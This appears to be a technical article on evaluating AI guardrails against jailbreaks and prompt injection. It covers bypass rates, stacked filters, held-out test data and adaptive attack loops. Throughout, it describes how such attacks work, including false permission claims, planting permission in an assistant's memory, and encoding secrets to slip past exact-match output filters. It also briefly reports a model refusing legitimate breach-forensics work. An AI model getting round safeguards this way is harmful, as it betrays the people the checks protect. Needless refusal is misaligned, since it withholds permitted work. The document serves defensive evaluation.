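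The 41% figure isolates the effect of the attack technique, which is useful to someone studying that technique. The 63% figure also includes the guard's ordinary misses, which matter just as much to a developer. The choice makes an even bigger difference for ShieldGemma 2B, which flagged only 168 of the 600 harmful items before the attack. A bypass rate computed on those 168 leaves out the 432 it had already missed.

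**Input and output checks.** Published pass rates for these two kinds of check often have different meanings. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a survey that also tested guards against nine attack methods. Its term for the bypass rate is the "pass guardrail rate". For an input check, this is the share of attack prompts that the guard allows. For an output check, it is the share of attacks in which the guard fails to catch a harmful answer. If the model refuses, there is no harmful answer to miss, so the guard gets credit for the model's refusal. These are the averages with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model, which had an unguarded ASR of 23.7%:

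| Guard and position | Pass guardrail rate | Guarded ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, input | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard, output | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard, input | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| WildGuard, output | 15.8% | 15.8% |

Slightly fewer attacks succeeded when WildGuard checked inputs than when it checked outputs, even though it is more than twice as good on outputs when measured by pass rate. For the output checks, the pass rate is the same quantity as the guarded ASR.

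A better bypass rate for an output check divides the harmful answers it lets through by the harmful answers the model produces. For Llama Guard, that is roughly 22.5 ÷ 23.7, or 95%, which makes the guard look much weaker than "22.5%" does. The result is approximate because some of the attack methods wrote new prompts for each guard.

Reporting the numbers separately avoids some of this confusion. *SelfGrader* (2026), for example, reports the attack success rate (ASR), pass rate and false positive rate for each guardrail.

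Some guardrails can refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, so the bypass rate depends on whether a referral counts as letting an attack through. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of pattern rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One judge referred 47 of those 560 to human review. Yang scored every result twice, once with referrals as catches and once as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right scoring depends on whether the product has someone to read the referrals, so an evaluator should decide how to count them before the test.

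### Three chances that cannot simply be multiplied

Consider an agent with a check on its inputs and another on its outputs. An attack succeeds if it passes the input check, moves the model to comply, and then passes the output check. So:

guarded ASR = P(attack passes the input check) × P(model complies, given that the attack passed) × P(output check passes, given that the model complied)

The condition after "given that" matters because evaluators typically measure a filter's bypass rate and a model's compliance rate separately, each over all attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives the guarded ASR only if the events are independent, meaning that attacks that pass the filter work on the model as often as attacks the filter stops.

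An invented example shows how far off the multiplication can be. A tester runs 200 attacks on an agent, and 80 succeed without a guardrail, so the unguarded ASR is 40%. An input guardrail lets 50 of the 200 through, a bypass rate of 25%. There is no output check. The guarded ASR depends on how many of those 50 are among the 80 that work:

| Attacks let through that work on the model | Guarded ASR | Robustness gap | Relative reduction |
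|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 40 points | 100% |
| 20 of 50 | 10% | 30 points | 75% |
| 50 of 50 | 25% | 15 points | 37.5% |

The middle row shows the case where getting past the guardrail is independent of working on the model, so the guarded ASR is 25% × 40% = 10%. If the guardrail stops every attack that works, the guarded ASR is zero. If it blocks all the attacks that the model would have refused anyway and lets through only ones that work, the guarded ASR is 25%. The same bypass rate can therefore give a gap of anywhere from 15 to 40 points, and testing the guardrail more thoroughly on its own wouldn't narrow that range.

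For any filter that only blocks, the guarded ASR can't be higher than the bypass rate or the unguarded ASR, whichever is smaller. Nor can it be lower than their sum minus 100%, or lower than zero. Within those limits, the correlation between the two events decides the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two safeguards facing the same input, and it holds for any two yes-or-no events with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂:

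P(both happen) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation, which is zero for independent events. In the invented example, ρ is about −0.47 in the top row of the table and 0.71 in the bottom row.

The correlation ρ could plausibly be positive or negative. Filters and models both reject blatant requests, which raises ρ and makes the guarded ASR higher than multiplication predicts. Scrambled text may get past a filter and then confuse the model, which lowers ρ. Pai's disguised injections showed both patterns, working less often than the plain templates on Llama and more often on Gemini.

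Llama Guard's results in the *SoK* on jailbreak guardrails show a positive correlation between getting past the guard and succeeding against the model. As an input check, Llama Guard let through 70.4% of attacks on a model with an unguarded ASR of 23.7%. Multiplying the two rates gives a predicted guarded ASR of 16.7%, but the measured ASR was 22.7%. Although the guard blocked about 30% of all attacks, the robustness gap was one percentage point.

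The breakdown by attack method shows why. Llama Guard stopped 52% of prompts from the AutoDAN method, but only 2% of AutoDAN prompts worked on the unguarded model. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without a guard, and Llama Guard stopped none of its attacks.

The survey found a similar mismatch for another guard, GuardReasoner. Its output check had the lowest pass rate of all, 14.1%, while its input check let through 28.0% of attacks. Yet the guarded ASR was slightly lower with the input check (13.5%) than with the output check (14.1%). Wang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the output check overlaps with the model's own refusals. Their definition of the pass rate for output checks may also explain part of the mismatch.

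The same problem arises when a developer stacks several guardrails and multiplies their miss rates. Two of Yang's language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2% (29 actions). The pattern rules missed 13.4%, and combining them with one of these judges lowered the miss rate to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts.

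This suggests that a second filter adds more when it works differently from the first, since there is little reason to expect a regular expression and a language model to fail on the same text. But nobody was attacking the filters in Yang's study, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from outside the domain they were written for.

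Alotaibi and Ahmed put six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, leaving out the strong guard model, and attacked each one separately. The attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 65% to 75%. Multiplying the six rates gives an estimated ASR of about 14% for the full stack. A more careful estimate, which counts only the harmful requests on which the attacker had beaten every safeguard, gives 47%. When they attacked the assembled stack, the ASR was 57%.

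Multiplying the ASRs fails here mainly because four of the six safeguards did almost nothing. On 800 attack prompts, two never changed the model's answer and two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Their ASRs are close to 74% because that is the ASR of the model without safeguards, so multiplying them counts the model's own refusals several times.

The remaining ten points, between 47% and 57%, are harder to explain. Safeguards in a stack run in sequence, and some change the text that the next one reads, so testing each safeguard alone can't reproduce the conditions in the stack. The stack still beat its best single safeguard by about seven points.

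### Guardrails that do more than block

So far we have assumed that a guardrail either stops an attack or has no effect on the agent. Many agent guardrails respond in other ways, such as prompting the agent for a new plan, and then even the limits on the guarded ASR no longer hold.

The household-robot benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows this. It disguises 300 unsafe instructions, such as starting a fire, with five jailbreak methods. GPT-4o plans the robot's actions in a simulated home. The bypass rate is the share of these episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The benchmark measures harm separately. If the task has an annotated goal state, harm is determined from the final state of the simulated home. Otherwise, a language model judges the robot's actions. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the episodes ended in harm.

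The table gives averages over the five attacks, with Llama Guard reading only the instruction text. The last two columns are calculated from the benchmark's figures:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Episodes ending in harm | Robustness gap | Harm predicted by multiplying | Least harm possible by blocking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% | 23.9 points | 39.2% | 29.8% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 12.2 points | 38.4% | 28.2% |
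| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.0% | 20.1% | 27.6 points | 19.1% | 0% |

RoboGuard and AgentSpec have nearly the same bypass rate, but RoboGuard's robustness gap is almost twice as large. Llama Guard let through half as many attacks as RoboGuard, yet the two were within four points of each other on harm. Ranking the three by bypass rate would put RoboGuard last, although it prevented far more harm than AgentSpec.

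RoboGuard also reduced harm by more than blocking alone could. It intervened in about 18% of episodes, so stopping those episodes would have lowered the harm rate by at most 18 points, to 29.8%, but the rate fell to 23.9%. The discrepancy was larger with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, where RoboGuard intervened in 7% of episodes and harm fell by 18 points, from 41.9% to 23.7%. These differences look too large for chance, so RoboGuard probably changed the outcome of some episodes that the benchmark counts as bypasses.

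Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning. When RoboGuard finds that a plan breaks a safety rule, it sends the violation back to the planner, which writes a new plan. AgentSpec checks single actions against rules and has no such step. The explanation is plausible, but it fits badly with the benchmark's definition of a bypass as a case where the guardrail never intervenes, since a guardrail must intervene to trigger a new plan. The benchmark may record a bypass whenever a revised plan goes ahead. If so, RoboGuard's 82% bypass rate includes some of its successes and isn't comparable with AgentSpec's 80%.

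Harm can also occur after the guardrail intervenes. Under one of the five attacks, RoboSafe's bypass rate was 4.0%, but 4.4% of episodes ended in harm. The difference is about one episode, so it shows only that this can happen. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot carries it out, so the robot may have caused the harm before RoboSafe intervenes.

A guardrail can have a negative robustness gap. SmoothLLM, one of the defences in the *SoK* on jailbreak guardrails, makes several copies of a prompt with some characters swapped and takes a vote on the model's responses. Adding it raised the average ASR from 23.7% to 30.3%. Most of the rise came from one multi-turn method, ActorAttack, whose success rate went from 22.7% to 89.3%. The *SoK* suggests that swapping characters helps mainly against machine-generated gibberish. That would explain why SmoothLLM failed to stop ActorAttack, but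 not why the attack succeeded so much more often with SmoothLLM in place.

An evaluator can catch such cases by running every attack on the agent with and without the guardrail and recording the results in pairs. The robustness gap is the share of attacks that succeed only without the guardrail, minus the share that succeed only with it. For a filter that only blocks, the second share should be zero apart from randomness in the model and the judge.

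Alotaibi and Ahmed report paired results for one of their safeguards, which works much like SmoothLLM. They made 300 attempts with it and 300 without. In 43 pairs the attack succeeded only without the safeguard, and in 15 it succeeded only with it, so the gap was 28 out of 300, or about nine percentage points. The search was random and ran for longer against the guarded model, so the 15 pairs don't prove that the safeguard helped the attacker. Reporting only the average success rates, 74% without the safeguard and 65% with it, would have hidden those pairs.

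## Choosing the attacks and the harmless requests

Most evaluators use a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the guardrail under test. The list takes few resources to run, and evaluators can test the guarded and unguarded agents on exactly the same attacks. But a badly chosen list can make a weak guardrail look strong or a decent guardrail look useless.

### Building the attack set

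An attack combines a goal, such as stealing the user's calendar, with a technique for getting past the defences, such as a cipher. The goals should be chosen first because they determine what the test measures. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the goals in *GuardSet-X* from more than 150 written policies in eight fields and tested 19 guardrails. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity items but only 4% of those that broke rules taken from the EU's AI Act. A tester could therefore give this guard almost any score between 4% and 76% by changing the mix of the two. The sensible goals for testing a real product are those that would benefit an attacker, so a test of the email agent needs plenty of data theft and few requests for bomb recipes.

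Someone should then read each goal in plain words and check that it is harmful. Most of the ten political prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined would have failed this check. Injection tests can also mislabel harmless text as attacks. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) built *AgentRedBench* to test agents that work with office software. An agent under attack makes many tool calls, and most of the results contain nothing from the attacker. If Dingeto and Leeney had labelled every result from a poisoned application as an attack, between a quarter and a half of their "attacks" would have been bare confirmations and error messages. They therefore counted only results that carried the injected text and were at least 120 characters long.

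The tester can then combine each goal with several techniques, ideally one for each weakness described earlier. Trying each goal once with no technique as well lets the tester separate the guard's ordinary misses from the effect of the technique.

Duplicated templates make a test set look bigger than it is. Wrapping 50 goals in ten templates gives 500 prompts, but a guard that recognises one template catches all 50 prompts that use it. Public jailbreak collections probably have this problem, since people copy and edit the templates that work. Dingeto and Leeney limited it by allowing at most five scenarios for each combination of application and attack type. Reporting results separately for each template also helps.

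The set should include conversations as well as single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 commercial models both ways, without added guardrails. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 3% on single prompts to 25% in conversations where the attacker could respond to refusals, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18% to 73%. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 35 percentage points, so neither kind of test can replace the other. Guards may follow a different pattern. Kang and colleagues found them more reliable on conversations than on single requests, perhaps because a guard that sees the whole conversation has more evidence.

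### Young's test of new prompts

Guards tend to do worse on new prompts than on familiar, published ones, a drop in accuracy called the generalisation gap. Young measured it in November 2025 with the ten guards and 1,445 prompts mentioned earlier, which cover 21 categories of attack. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections (about 800 attacks and 500 harmless requests) and wrote another 135 attacks and ten harmless requests. Many of the new attacks present a request as academic research or company business instead of stating it bluntly.

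The table gives five of the results. The last column is a calculation from Young's figures, which assumes that each guard did equally well on the harmless prompts in both sets:

| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap (points) | Estimated gap on attacks alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 46 |
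| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |

Part of the published gap is an artefact of how Young put the sets together. Harmless requests make up 38.5% of the public set but only 6.9% of the new one, so a guard that let everything through would show a gap of almost 32 points while behaving the same on both. Llama Guard 3 8B came close to this. On attacks alone, its gap is only three points, which could easily be chance with just 135 new attacks.

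Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for products that expect new attacks because it has the smallest generalisation gap. That seems like a mistake, since a guard that guessed at random would have no gap at all. Granite Guardian caught about half the attacks in each set and misclassified 34% of the harmless prompts.

Qwen3Guard's gap, however, is real. It caught about 91% of the public attacks and 30% of the new ones. Young suspects that the model was trained on the public benchmarks or very similar prompts, but accepts that the study can't prove this. The new prompts may instead be harder, or some of them may not be attacks.

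Young's published examples give some support to the second explanation. They include a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandparent has died, and someone who asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. In the study, a guard should block requests in both categories. A shop may well want its refund agent to resist the refund request, but a guard trained on categories like violence and crime would not be expected to flag it. Blocking the question about chemicals would be a false positive in most products. The guards together got 97% of the business-framed prompts wrong, and because every guard failed, the prompts are a more likely cause than any one guard's training data.

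A few further tests would help separate the explanations:

- Write fresh prompts in the blunt style of the public ones, asking for the same kinds of harm. If Qwen3Guard still catches about 91%, it hasn't just memorised the benchmark, and the style of Young's new prompts must explain most of the fall.
- Put the public goals into the new business and research framings. If accuracy collapses on goals that the guard otherwise catches, the framing is what defeats it.
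- Ask people who don't know where each prompt came from to rate its harmfulness, and drop the attacks that they consider harmless.
- Compare guards released before and after a benchmark's publication, since the earlier ones can't have trained on it.

Bassani and Sanchez reworded a known template and found that familiarity with a particular template can matter a great deal. For Qwen3Guard, both explanations probably contribute, but Young's data can't show how many of the 61 points each accounts for.

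### Holding data out

Developers who train a guard usually test it on a random part of each dataset, so the test prompts closely resemble prompts in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a guard's scores. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a language model (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt), using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The AUC was 0.996 with random splits, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that.

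For the six datasets that come with an official test portion, leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it by 1 to 25 points. The classifiers could exploit features that distinguish one dataset from another. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was usually enough to label the prompt correctly. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to eliminating the drop in accuracy.

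Fomin compared results on prompts from the same source with and without that source in the training data, which keeps the difficulty roughly constant. The largest loss was less than half of the 61 points Qwen3Guard lost in Young's results, which suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The comparison is rough, though, because Fomin studied another kind of classifier, and a guard that had trained on the exact test prompts could lose more.

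Leaving out datasets is only one option. AgentRedBench has 215 scenarios in which an attacker plants text in one of 24 workplace applications, such as Gmail or Salesforce. A language model writes the injected text afresh for each run. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier, AgentRedGuard, on tool results from these runs and tested it on material it had not seen:

| Left out of training | Attacks caught |
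|---|---|
| Four applications (Slack, Linear, Salesforce and a calendar) | 99.2% |
| One of the three main attack types at a time | 82–89% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% |

The first figure is the least informative because the same two Claude models wrote both the training attacks and the attacks on the four unseen applications. Dingeto and Leeney note that the attacks share features, such as fake audit-log markers, that a small classifier can learn. A new application makes little difference to detection if the attacks on it look familiar. They don't report a test in which the application, the attack type and the attacker are all new, and detection there would probably be lower.

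A developer who trains a guard could hold data out as follows:

1. Label every attack with its source dataset, its attack family, the application it targets and the person or model that wrote it.
2. Find near-duplicates and keep each cluster together, so that no template appears in both training and testing.
3. Leave out one whole group, such as a family or an application, and train on the rest. Set the threshold using data from the training groups only.
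4. Test on the group left out, then repeat with each of the others.
5. Leave out combinations too, such as a new family in a new application.
6. Report the worst group along with the average, since an attacker can choose where to strike.

Even when the training and test data are cleanly split, a test can fail to show that a guard has learned a shortcut. Dingeto and Leeney tried a version of AgentRedGuard that read the user's request along with the tool result. It caught 100% of the attacks in their held-out data with no false positives. They then paired harmless tool results with requests from the attack scenarios, and the guard flagged 80% of these pairs. It had learned which requests belonged to the attack scenarios. Swapping the pairs takes very little effort, and evaluators should do it whenever a guard gets a perfect score.

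An evaluator who buys a finished guard can't control its training data, so the nearest equivalent is to write attacks after the guard's release and keep them private. Dingeto and Leeney keep their scenarios closed for this reason. They run other people's guards themselves and send back overall scores, and they keep about a fifth of the scenarios under stricter secrecy. New versions add scenarios without changing the old ones, so scores on the same version remain comparable. The drawback is that outsiders can't read the scenarios to check that they are sound, as they can with Young's examples.

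Choosing attacks because they have already worked also changes the result, by inflating the robustness gap. It does save effort, since an attack that never works can't show a guardrail's benefit. AgentRedGuard cut attack success against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 87.1% to 11.0%, a gap of 76 points, on the 163 scenarios where an attack had already succeeded against the unguarded agent at least once. If attacks in the other 52 scenarios would have failed with or without the guardrail, the gap over all 215 is about 58 points.

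The 215 attacks were selected from 1,731 candidates, and each had worked at least partly on Haiku. Dingeto and Leeney say that the success rates are therefore upper bounds but that the ranking of models holds. The ranking is also doubtful, at least for Haiku, because the filter targeted Haiku's weaknesses and not those of the other models.

### Choosing the harmless requests

The test set also needs two kinds of harmless requests. Ordinary traffic shows what normal users will experience, and innocent requests that look dangerous show whether the guard can distinguish them from attacks.

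The harmless requests have to resemble the product's real traffic. Fomin's main classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of everyday questions and instructions, but 17.4% of real office emails from the energy company Enron. The second figure is the relevant one for the email agent. Fomin also prompted a language model to act as a security analyst and look for injections. It caught 93% of them and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless texts overall, but 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

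*The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco's Talos security researchers, describes a real case of a harmless request that looked dangerous. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was responding to a breach when its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. Evidence from a break-in naturally contains many things that look like an attack. Kang and colleagues created harder harmless examples by having a language model rewrite each unsafe item as a permitted one on the same topic. A guard that reacts to alarming words will flag both versions. Young's question about household chemicals would fit well in such a set, where letting it through would count as correct.

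When testing for injections, the equivalent of a harmless request is a document with innocent instructions, such as an email asking staff to send invoices to a new address. AgentRedGuard flagged one of 404 synthetic harmless tool results and none of 110 from realistic runs, though the latter figure is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7%. The synthetic results were mostly easy cases such as empty lists and error messages. Neither set seems to focus on genuine audit notices or forwarding instructions, which a guard trained on fake ones would be most likely to block by mistake.

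The tester should report the false-positive rate separately for the two kinds of harmless request. A combined rate depends on how many of each kind are in the set, and a developer can lower it just by adding easy requests.

### How closely test attacks resemble real ones

Research test sets contain many ciphers, forged labels and elaborate role-plays. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) gives a rare view of what attackers type in practice, using prompt logs from attackers' machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

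Attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers said they owned the target machines. Others called the work a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, or split it across several sessions. One wrote the claim of permission into the assistant's saved memory, so it applied to every later session. In another case, a model flagged a bulk-mail scheme as "phishing-adjacent", then dropped the objection when the operator claimed the recipients were former users of the site.

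A test for malicious users should therefore include many plain requests with a false claim of permission. These are easy to write but hard to label, because an honest security tester would send the same words. Even with the logs, Cisco Talos could not always tell whether an operator was authorised, and a filter that sees only one message cannot. The developer has to decide how the product should handle an unverified claim, and whoever runs the test can then label the honest and dishonest versions by that rule.

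Several of the operators in the logs worked in Turkish, French, Spanish or Portuguese, which English-only tests like Young's don't cover. A tester who adds translated attacks should translate the harmless requests too. Otherwise, a guard that flags everything in Turkish will appear to perform very well in that language.

Cisco Talos doesn't report how often attackers used each method or how often it worked, and people who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than most. The logs cover malicious users but not prompt injections, and the analysis doesn't separate the models' own refusals from blocks by a filter. One operator building tools to flood websites with traffic met repeated refusals, but only after the model had supplied the basic software. Another switched to an uncensored model after the first one refused.

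Attackers also have no reason to use ciphers while a simple lie works. If a guardrail stopped the lie, many would probably try something harder, so the logs are a good reason to add plain requests to a test set while keeping the technical attacks.

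## Testing with attackers who adapt to the guardrail

An attacker who is blocked by a guardrail can rewrite the attack and try again. A static attack set doesn't include these retries, so it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do. If the listed attacks achieve 10% of the goals against a guarded agent, anyone with the list can achieve at least that much, and someone who reworks the failed attacks will probably achieve more. The bound can be very loose. A search program got past Kanwat's retrained guard on almost twelve times as many items as a fixed list did.

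A fixed list doesn't give a bound of this kind on the robustness gap. It can underestimate the ASR of either agent, so the measured gap may be too large or too small. Both errors occur in the studies below.

### How an adaptive attack works

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the guarded system behaves. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe nearly all such attacks as a loop with four steps:

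1. **Propose:** write one or more candidate attacks.
2. **Score:** run them against the guarded agent and measure how close each came to the goal.
3. **Select:** keep the most promising ones.
4. **Update:** use the results to change what the next round proposes.

A person can run this loop, and so can a language model that rewrites earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning also retrains the attacking model on its successes. Gradient methods use the target model's weights to calculate which word fragments to swap.

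What the attacker can see determines how much each round of the loop can learn:

| The attacker sees | What the loop can use | Whom this resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The calculated effect of each small change | Someone attacking a guard that anyone can download |
| Scores | Whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one | A customer of a filter that returns a confidence score |
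| Verdicts or outcomes only | Whether the attempt worked | An ordinary user, or a fraudster who sees whether the money arrives |
| Nothing | No feedback, so the attacker must prepare the attack elsewhere | A stranger who sends one email |

Attackers with more access to a model sometimes succeed less often, even though they could ignore the extra information. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The gradient method, which used the model's weights, succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, while the method that saw only the agent's responses succeeded in 45.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to the gradient method being unstable at practical amounts of computation.

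*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with PIGuard, a small classifier that removes suspected injections from tool results. When the attack program received only the success rate of each injection, its ASR was 28.0%. When it also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its ASR fell to 23.4%, largely because it began writing text that passed the filter but no longer changed what the agent did. Such a drop reveals a weakness in the attack program, so a tester with full access should still run the simpler attacks and report the highest ASR.

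*AttriGuard* clearly states its attacker's access and budget. The attacker reads a description of the defence, sees which tool calls the defence blocked, and gets 200 full runs of the agent per test case.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported ASRs near zero, but the adaptive attacks had ASRs above 90% against most of the defences.

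Three of the defences reword the prompt. One of them, Spotlighting, marks off the text that comes from tools, and another repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but an automated search got above 95%. Three other defences train the model to resist attacks. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

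Two more defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the tool results, so MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the check. With a full description of MELON, the search quickly found injections that behave differently in the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

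The remaining four are detectors, so they are guardrails in the strict sense. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search reached a success rate of 94% against PromptGuard, 90% against both Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. The attack program had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They tested each defence on the benchmarks its own designers had used, with whichever attack they thought most likely to work. A developer therefore can't choose between MELON and PIGuard by comparing MELON's 95% with PIGuard's 71%.

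The study does, however, include unguarded agents, which allows a comparison of the kind this subject needs. The search had up to 800 tries per scenario against every agent, on a set of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column is the median number of tries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search never succeeded:

| Model | Guardrail | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median tries |
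|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

PIGuard's robustness gap on Gemini is 30 points with the fixed attack and 29 with the search, but the relative reduction falls from 100% to 29%. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack result would think PIGuard had solved the problem.

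On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never works, with or without a guardrail, so it shows no benefit from any of the three products. Under the adaptive search, PIGuard prevents about a quarter of the attacks and Model Armor about a fifth. People usually recommend adaptive testing because it exposes weak guardrails, but here it also reveals a benefit that the fixed attack missed. However, PIGuard also cuts the share of legitimate tasks completed on Gemini from 74% to 39%.

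Stacking filters doesn't guarantee protection either. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that layered filters cut the success rate of fixed attacks to 0% on one test set, but an attack adapted to the filters succeeded 71% of the time.

Some defences, such as Progent, hold up better. Progent limits which tools the agent may call, based on the user's request, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The 2.6% figure is weak evidence of robustness, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one was probably a poor attack. Ma and colleagues' automated search is better evidence, and it also had little effect against Progent.

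### People and programs as attackers

Red teaming means attacking a system, for its owner or for research, to find its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ran a public red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was running.

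On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of the search, which would probably also have done better with several independent runs. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

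The contest also shows why it is hard to measure a robustness gap with human attackers. In one scenario, participants attacked six models with and without PromptGuard, and for five of them the share of successful submissions was higher with the guard. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. The contest paid extra for short attacks, so people who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked counted as another success. Participants also put more effort into some challenges than others. A tester who wants to measure the gap with human attackers should assign people to the two agents at random, give everyone the same number of tries, and count goals achieved rather than successful submissions.

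After that contest, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model at OpenAI in *GPT-Red* by having it compete against defending models that were learning at the same time. On scenarios from a later public contest, the attacking model found more successful attacks than the human participants had.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks carried over from that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then had 16 cooperating AI agents attack Gemini 4 Argon with its external filters switched off. The swarm succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios within 320 tries. The attacks tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, so the result measures whether the model follows a third party's instructions. A model might resist more when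 the action is plainly harmful.

The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the swarm, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries. When three weaker Gemini models were used instead, the attacks succeeded in none. A tester using any of the weaker models would have reported perfect resistance, and any such result will go out of date as better attackers appear.

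### Secrets that are known exactly

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a defence that never failed. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They placed three secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's instructions and tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and defender. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and built on the five that came closest, for up to 500 rounds.

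Adding security rules to the instructions failed after 49 rounds. Screening the user's messages with patterns and a language model failed after 39. The most durable defence based on instructions lasted 277. But when ordinary code checked every answer for text from the instructions and blocked any match, nothing leaked in a reported 15,000 attacks. (The six runs described, at 5,000 attacks each, would come to 30,000.)

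The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring program both look for exact text matches. If the model had spelled out a token letter by letter or encoded it, the answer would have passed the filter and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also weakened the attack, since the loop used the same score to choose which prompts to keep. An encoded leak would have scored zero, so the score did little to guide the search towards this weakness in the filter. A better scorer would check whether the attacker could recover the secret from the answer, whatever its form.

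The study also says that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which overstates its results. One configuration used every defence except the output check, and in 5,000 attacks it leaked fragments of its instructions but none of the secrets. Its worst leak scored 0.1, while leaking a single secret would have scored 0.3.

Even so, a secret that the developer knows exactly is easier to protect than a broad category of harm. The developer can list the three secrets, and a program can search for them without interpreting anything, so no argument will change the result. Nobody can list every dangerous answer about chemistry, and a recipe still works when it is paraphrased. Because a password has to be exact, an attacker must get the model to encode it or reveal it through hints. Some of the attacks found hints in how the model's refusals changed with the question. A developer can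 also keep a password out of the model's input, which isn't possible with chemistry that the model learned in training.

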